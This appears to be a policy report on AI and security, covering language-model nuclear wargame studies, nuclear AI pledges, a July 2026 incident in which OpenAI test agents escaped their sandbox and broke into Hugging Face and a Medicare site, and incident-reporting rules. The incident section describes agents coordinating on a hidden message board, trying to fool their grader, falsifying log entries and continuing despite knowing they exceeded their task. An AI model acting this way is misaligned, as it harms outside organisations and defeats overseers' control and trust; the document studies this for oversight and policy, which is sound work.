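About 999 in 1,000 alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but designers can't replace them with reliable estimates because nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack on which to train or test the software. An official therefore needs a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the same system.

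### Eight copies of a model

Rivera and colleagues published an early simulation in January 2024. Eight copies of the same model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could send messages to the other countries and take up to three actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. One scenario began with an invasion, another began with a cyberattack, and the third was neutral.

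They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level $k$ the score

$$2^k-4$$

A conciliatory action (level 1) scored −2, and a nuclear attack (level 6) scored 60. All the models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (misreported in the paper as 256%).

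Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues treat this version separately because it does not represent the models that companies release.

A model's average escalation score can mislead an official. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat scored 4.44, but GPT-4 never used violence, while Llama-2-Chat occasionally launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took many more mildly escalatory actions. Those actions might matter to an official worried about an arms race, but the rare extreme choices are a better guide to the risk of nuclear war.

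The instructions probably encouraged some of this behaviour. Rivera and colleagues gave the countries conflicting goals, and some wanted to change the world order. The researchers also suggest, but have not tested, that the models may have learned from the international relations literature, which says more about how states escalate than about how they step back. They describe their results as an "illustrative proof-of-concept" and accept that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

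### Models and human experts

A simulation without human players can't show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and had them work in 48 teams to advise an American president during a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams in the same game, which had two rounds and 21 possible actions but no nuclear option.

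The more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically.

Small changes to the set-up affected the results. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's instructions to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation to the briefing. The models also chose more aggressive actions if they first wrote out a longer discussion between the team members, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level of aggression.

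### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

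In 95% of the games, at least one side launched tactical nuclear strikes, meaning limited ones on military targets. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's cities. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options involved concession or withdrawal. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, and the paper is inconsistent about which models chose it. Payne's rules included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. In the main text, he writes that GPT-5.2 reached full-scale war twice through such accidents and that only Gemini chose it. But in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose it, so a reader who quoted one of them would misreport a striking result. His table of nuclear use counts both accidents as full-scale war, and its figures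 for tactical strikes may also include accidents.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities earned much less until one side had actually used a nuclear weapon. The models did not receive the numerical values of the options, but they received the outcomes of earlier turns and could learn from them. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths had no effect on who won.

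Some of the scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, each leader read in the briefing that the other was about to launch a first strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that attacked after reading this was partly following instructions. But the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

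Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight in games with one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening stories. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two influences.

He also responds to the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He argues that models with identical briefings behaved very differently, and that each behaved consistently when it switched sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded restraint.

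### A later test with real countries

Jensen and colleagues published the closest later test in August 2026. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, the company behind the chemistry benchmark DualChem. Scale has also worked on military decision software for the US government, so it has an interest in how officials see such tools. The researchers asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear scenarios, half of them on escalation, with real countries in the leading role. Unlike Payne's game, the test had no opponent and nothing to win. Each model answered every question five times, with the options randomly reordered each time.

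The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about escalation. They chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

These figures look very different from Payne's, but his 95% counts games and the 2% counts single answers. An average game in Payne's study contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, regardless of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

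$$1-0.98^{31}\approx 0.47$$

The counting method explains much, but not all, of the difference. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the choice of models is less likely to explain the rest. The more probable causes are Payne's rules and scenarios, and an opponent that was also escalating.

Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by adding sentences stating that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. For three of the eight models, this significantly increased the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The country being advised had a larger effect: on average, the models gave such answers 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The researchers do not call this difference bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others.

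### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

A model that plays a president in a simulation makes the final decision, whereas a real advisory system would make suggestions that officials could reject. The real system would also have its own instructions and documents, and intelligence about an actual adversary. Officials therefore can't infer from the simulations how often such a system would recommend a nuclear strike.

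The researchers largely agree with this. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that his scenarios are deliberately artificial. He still considers the work relevant because he expects AI to help select targets and assess the risk of escalation. Jensen and colleagues object that earlier studies of nuclear decisions did not properly separate a model's lasting tendencies from the effects of a particular wording or a single run. They want anyone who deploys a system to test it with the instructions and tools it will use. Lamparth and colleagues advise against treating models as direct substitutes for human recommendations.

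Some of the findings are still useful for judging an adviser, because they don't depend on who wins a game. The most important is that a model can give different answers to the same question. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a single answer, probably with a fluent explanation, and no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

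Lamparth and colleagues also found that their simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to. It made no significant difference whether the instructions described the whole team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". A staff that used such a model to collect a range of opinions would mostly get the same opinion repeated. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Lamparth and colleagues expected the discussions to improve, so the finding should be tested again on newer models.

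Payne's paper also shows how a finding can change when another researcher summarises it. He writes that Lamparth and colleagues found language models "significantly more aggressive than human participants". They actually reported that the models' responses broadly matched those of the experts but could be more aggressive under some conditions. A policy adviser who read only Payne's summary would get a simpler and more alarming result.

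### The pledges, in order

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, included a similar commitment. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and Rivera and colleagues published their study in January 2024, so these pledges cannot have come from simulations with language models.

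Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons fit well with nuclear doctrine. Governments have long wanted weapons that fire when the leader orders it and never otherwise, and a machine that could launch them on its own would defeat that purpose. Earlier experience with computers may also have contributed to the pledges. Rivera and colleagues cite research that found heavily automated wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use.

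Members of Congress were also worried before the simulations appeared, and in 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey proposed a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle was the same as in the three Western governments' paper, but China had not signed that paper, so the Lima affirmation was diplomatically important.

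Congress included a similar principle in section 1638 of the annual defence act the following month. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* summarises it as saying that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or the checks that confirm an order is genuine, and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require "positive human actions". The section is titled "Sense of Congress", which usually marks an opinion rather than an enforceable duty.

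Work on the provision probably began before the Lima meeting, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected it with the position of Biden and China. The House committee released the final bill only three weeks after the meeting, and Encode describes "extensive engagement" with Congress over the section. Campaigners could have used the studies by Rivera and Lamparth, which were public by then, but AGORA's summary includes nothing specific to those studies' results, such as a requirement to test models for escalation.

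On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that went further than the US-China statement, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers all of nuclear command, control and communications, and demands "human control and oversight" of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The operative text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

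All of the nuclear weapons states either abstained or voted against the UN resolution, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. These votes need not contradict the states' promises, because a government can support human control over a launch and still refuse to let the General Assembly set rules for its warning and communications systems. The resolution also opens by describing disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons, a statement that states relying on these weapons have reason to dislike.

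The Assembly also adopted a more general resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations account lists the United States, Russia, North Korea and Israel among the opponents, but Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. Their reservations about the nuclear resolution were therefore probably about nuclear weapons rather than about discussing military AI at the UN. The United States objected to the general resolution because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI.

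Payne's study came out more than two months after these votes, and the study by Jensen and colleagues came out in August 2026, so neither can have influenced the decisions described here. When Jensen and colleagues counted the pledges, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea had made one. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry between states and by uneven commitments.

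### What the human sees

A leader can have complete control over the order to launch and still depend on AI for almost everything they know about the crisis. For example, a model could reduce two hundred intelligence reports to half a page and draft three responses, from which the leader chooses freely. This would satisfy the US-China statement, even though the model's output would determine which reports were left out and which responses were presented to the leader.

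The 2022 pledge by the three Western governments seems to cover this better, because it includes actions that inform the decision. But it does not specify how much a human has to do. Human involvement could mean that an analyst reads all the reports and writes a separate assessment, or that the analyst glances at the model's summary and approves it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Rivera and colleagues fear that officials with more information than they can read will come to follow a model's advice with little thought, so that the model makes the decision in practice. The pressure to rely on the model would be greatest in a nuclear crisis, when a leader may have only minutes to decide.

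A person overseeing a warning system can be most useful by doubting it. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to signal an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the few on his screen. He had a simple warning that he could compare with his own idea of an attack. A warning that came with a persuasive explanation and a list of supporting evidence might have been harder to reject.

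None of the four studies measured automation bias, because none had a person receive advice from a model. Researchers could measure it with an experiment like those that tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. They could present military officers with the same simulated crises and give a randomly chosen group advice from a model, some of it deliberately wrong. The results would show how often officers notice a mistake, and whether seeing the original reports or several of the model's answers helps them. Jensen and colleagues also call for studies of people working with models, which would be much closer to a real advisory system than another game between two models.

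Governments could collect some of this evidence themselves by recording how often officers overrule an AI system during exercises. If officers almost never do so, even when the exercise is designed to make the system wrong, their presence offers little protection. Governments are unlikely to publish these records, and one state can't inspect another's command system. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 would at least let each ask the other what it means by human control.

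## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: how an AI incident was reported to governments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement only a week after the break-in ended, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack. In September Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had also got into a website of Medicare, their national health insurance system, three months earlier.

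In the earlier cases, governments relied mostly on tests. Here they had to learn from accidents, and the company whose agents caused the accidents held most of the records.

### The break-in and the warnings before it

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden flag, as in AISI's capture-the-flag exercises. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They got out to the internet and obtained login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent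 was in system days before attack*.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network, and on 20 July its staff linked this activity to the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

People inside OpenAI had important evidence before the attack, but it did not reach those who could have used it to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs of agents breaking out of their test environments. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent use a message board that agents had improvised on a shared OpenAI system, and saw agents reach the internet without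 permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but the people on call advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared system. OpenAI paused the tests, repaired the system and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not grasp the significance of the message board.

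### Two reports on one day

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page joint report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that misbehave.

OpenAI had invited three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

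For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample favoured agents that had taken part, so it was a poor guide to how typical the behaviour was. For the third visit, OpenAI added a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the board.

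OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out the origins of the problem in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned fixes. They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for the rest.)

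OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report. It allowed at most thirty word-for-word quotations of the agents' reasoning, and its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report indicates it. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission makes praise of the arrangement less persuasive, but it gives little reason to doubt the findings they published.

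OpenAI's own report covers much more, from the first messages in May to the company's response in July. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check its main findings, but Wijk and colleagues had no opportunity to verify them and did not see the report before publication. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face had published more technical detail about the attack.

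The two reports agree on much of the cause. Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, and the agents kept trying them anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company concluded that its monitoring, which the outside investigators had agreed not to assess, had been inadequate.

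### How firm are the numbers and the motive?

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. These counts seem fairly reliable, because the investigators looked for the agents that wrote 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

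The participation rate depends on which agents are included in the total. The 700 participants were about 58% of the agents that ever used the board, but at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined. An official could hear any of these three figures, and would probably form a different impression from each.

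The motive is less certain. When it first disclosed its role, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had wanted to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags days before the attack, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The agents therefore hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked and then fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. In August OpenAI also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, but still called looking up solutions a primary driver.

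The investigators used AI software to read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label each agent's reasons. The software found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The order would reverse if 16 of the agents labeled as mainly interested in the scorer belonged in the other group. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they write that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

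The software was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. I consider it well established that the agents had the flags early, and very likely that they were interested in the scorer. I consider the claim that they prioritized the scorer over finding solutions tentative.

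If agents are only trying to get answers, a laboratory can help prevent incidents by keeping the answers out of reach, but if they are trying to fool their grader, the records of their behaviour also become a target. Agents successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small tests, apparently meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but investigators would depend on the same kind of record after another incident.

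The transcripts show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but nearly all continued. Early accounts were too generous to the agents, including one in Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that they might not have considered their work cheating. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. The fuller account appeared more than a month later.

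### The Medicare website

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents. In August it found that an unreleased model had reached non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June while looking for answers during an evaluation. The model had entered several Australian government websites that month. OpenAI said the model had not obtained personal health records.

The company emailed the Australian government about the breaches on 10 September, using a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, reports Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents tabled in parliament. So the government was responsible for some of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony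 Albanese made the breaches public in late September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI discovers its role | 20 July | 12 August |
| Officials learn of the event | By 20 July, apparently from the victim | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| The public learns of the event | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Late September |
| Delay from event to official notice | At most 9 days | 84 days |
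| Delay from OpenAI's discovery to official notice | None | 29 days |

The entry about officials in the Hugging Face column is the least certain. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, reports that "they", apparently Hugging Face, had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch about the attack.

The contrast is probably due largely to the victims' ability to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, so the public and the FBI did not have to wait for OpenAI to disclose it. In the Medicare case, the Australian government apparently depended on OpenAI to tell it about the intrusion.

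At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The first incident had led the company to discover the second and to search much more widely.

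### Responses in Washington

Members of Congress reacted within days. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened.

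On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, and he found its reply insufficient. In a second letter, Casar (2026) objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. He also asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident, because its reply had not named one. His letter relied heavily on the two August reports, including for the dates of the missed warnings. He could ask much better questions because of the reports, but he still had no way to make OpenAI answer them.

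In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the disclosure can't have caused the investigation, though it may have given the commission more to examine.

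On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies made commitments on auditing, internal controls and board review, but none of these includes a promise to tell the government about an incident. An outside auditor of the kind they promised might have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. The attack and the news from Australia probably contributed to the accord, but their influence is hard to separate from the companies' wish to avoid binding rules.

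### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies also defined two terms using "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. An *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the agents' task or keep humans in charge. An *SI control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of this, but where the danger was imminent or the operator could reasonably have foreseen it.

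The National Law Review explains that a control incident originates with an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. A control incident need not involve hacking, so an agent making an unauthorised payment could qualify. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden commands, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the trick is not itself a control incident.

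The Hugging Face attack fits the definition of an incident, and the Medicare breach probably does too. So does the takeover of OpenAI's internal system in late June, although it harmed no outside company. On 8 May, an agent with an accidentally impossible task tried to get internet access and failed, which might count as a near-miss. The July events are harder to classify because many agents were acting on requests from other agents. The definition excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source", and a company could dispute whether another agent is one. But the first agents to break out had received no such requests, so the episode as a whole would still count as an incident.

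The Hugging Face attack seems to have influenced the practices the agencies recommend. They advise companies to look for hidden communication channels between agents, keep logs that agents can't alter, and notify third parties whose systems an agent used on the way to its final target. They also want humans to verify the key facts of an incident, and companies to cross-check those facts with models from outside the family involved. Wijk and colleagues lacked this cross-check when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study its own behaviour.

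According to ExecutiveGov, the practices carry out a recommendation in the July 2025 AI Action Plan and build on a May 2026 NIST workshop, so the attack did not start the project. It more likely affected the project's content and urgency.

### An incident compared with a test

When AISI tested models' hacking ability on simulated networks, it could not say how they would fare against a real company that was defending itself. The Hugging Face attack was an accident, but it showed that agents could get deep into such a company's systems. It is also hard to dismiss as an artificial exercise, since a real company lost data. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI used the same phrase.

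The attack provides little evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with a public model, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards, launched a huge number of agents and let some of them run for days. It also doesn't show how well the defence worked. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, but it is unclear whether it could have stopped the full group.

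A single incident also doesn't show how often agents behave this way. AISI reported in August that agents in its own tests had acted against real people, so the behaviour was not unique to one laboratory. But to estimate a rate, a government would need to know how many similar runs ended without trouble, and only the laboratories have those records. An incident is probably most useful for deciding which tests to run next, because researchers can repeat a test with the safeguards on, or with achievable tasks instead of impossible ones, to find out what led to the behaviour.

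An incident is an even weaker warning because it comes after the harm. The fuller reports came out 44 days after the attack ended, and most of their evidence came from the company at fault. The Decoder reports that METR proposes having independent investigators also trace such behaviour back to a model's training. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

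### Should companies have to report?

The Australian incident is the strongest argument for mandatory reporting. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before it told the government, and it decided when and where to send the report. Voluntary sharing leaves these decisions to a company that may be embarrassed, worried about lawsuits or busy. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

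A deadline can shorten only the delay that follows discovery, though. In the Medicare case, 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything. If it had been obliged to report within 72 hours of finding out, the total delay would have been

$$55+3=58\text{ days}$$

which is still about eight weeks. Better monitoring could have saved more time than a reporting rule, and with Hugging Face a rule that covered only attacks on outsiders would have gained almost nothing.

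A broader rule that required OpenAI to report control incidents on its own network within 72 hours might have helped. OpenAI found the takeover on 5 July, so the government would have received a report by 8 July, three days before the main attack. But the report would probably have described a security flaw that the company had just repaired, because OpenAI's leaders had not understood the importance of the message board. An official would have needed considerable expertise to ask for the tests to stay paused.

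Broad reporting rules also have drawbacks. If companies must report every odd action by an agent, serious cases may be overlooked among trivial ones. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and companies may search less thoroughly if each discovery can lead to a penalty. The National Law Review already advises companies to consider having lawyers direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. This is sensible for a company, but it could make the evidence harder for everyone else to obtain.

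The October practices make sharing this information voluntary. They ask companies, after meeting any legal duty to report, to tell CAISSI (NIST's testing centre) and the NSA about incidents and near-misses, and to explain why the agents acted as they did. Voluntary reports could be franker than legally required ones, but the companies with the most to hide can stay silent, and the practices give CAISSI no power to demand their logs.

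A mixture of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems better than either alone. US aviation has long combined the two, requiring operators to report accidents and letting pilots report near-misses confidentially. For AI, governments could require prompt notice whenever an agent enters someone else's system, accept incomplete first reports, and protect companies that voluntarily report near-misses. Independent investigators would also need the power to obtain a company's records after a serious incident, because otherwise the company would decide what they could see.

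By the end of 2026, some laws required AI developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but it defines these mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk and may not cover a data theft like this one. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting limit, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

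Neither Trump's Super Intelligence Force nor the British government had decided whether laboratories should have to report incidents. Australia was considering mandatory reporting and planned an AI safety law for 2027.

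## International scientific assessments: the AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Most governments have no testing centre like the British and American ones. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, states that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Officials in those countries can rely on what companies publish or on a *scientific assessment*, a report in which a panel of experts states what the research as a whole supports.

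The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, and the UN panel's report followed on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the February report. Because of this overlap, a conclusion that appears in both reports doesn't represent two fully independent opinions.

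### Who writes the AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that Britain set the procedures on its own and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. Bengio's team presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before an international summit.

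Governments can nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on a draft of the AI Safety Report. Academics, civil society groups and companies also comment, and the companies that did so for the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a government can object to a finding but can't remove it. Panel members can also publish dissenting views, as Ireland's representative did in 2024, objecting that the tone of the interim version was "excessively negative".

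The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists 29 countries that nominated an expert. They include China but not the United States, where most frontier models come from.

The interim version used only published sources, and Pouget and colleagues criticised it for having no way to take in classified or company data. This is a serious limitation on security questions. AISI helps run the report's secretariat but shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies, so writers who stick to published work can't use that research.

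The 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025. It focuses on risks from the most capable models and drops subjects the 2025 edition included, such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN panel was going to cover broader concerns. Bengio's team also publishes shorter updates between editions, the first in 2025.

### Who writes the UN report

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025, according to the digital policy project CADE. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 of them for three years. They come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel, with two each from the United States and China. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Governments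 therefore choose who writes the UN report but have no say over its text.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March, and Ressa said at the launch that its members had written the report in about a month and a half, using figures that ran through May. (Her remarks come from an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.) The panel will report every year and can issue briefs on particular subjects in between. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

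In its disclaimer, the panel calls the report "a broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer doesn't list the points on which members disagreed. Ressa described a stricter standard when she told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on".

### What the two reports conclude

| | AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
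| Cyberattacks | Company analyses "indicate" that criminals and state-linked groups use AI to help with attacks | Criminals "have been documented" using AI to help with attacks |
| Biological weapons | Tests of some models "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices | "Studies show" that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is uncertain |
| Loss of control | Experts disagree, and some find it "implausible" | The risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy |
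| Military use | No chapter | No chapter |

Neither group attaches a probability to any of these statements. Readers have to infer how confident each group is from verbs such as "indicate" and "show", which people interpret differently. Climate scientists dealt with this problem by giving certain phrases a numerical meaning, so that "very likely" in their assessments means a probability of at least 90%.

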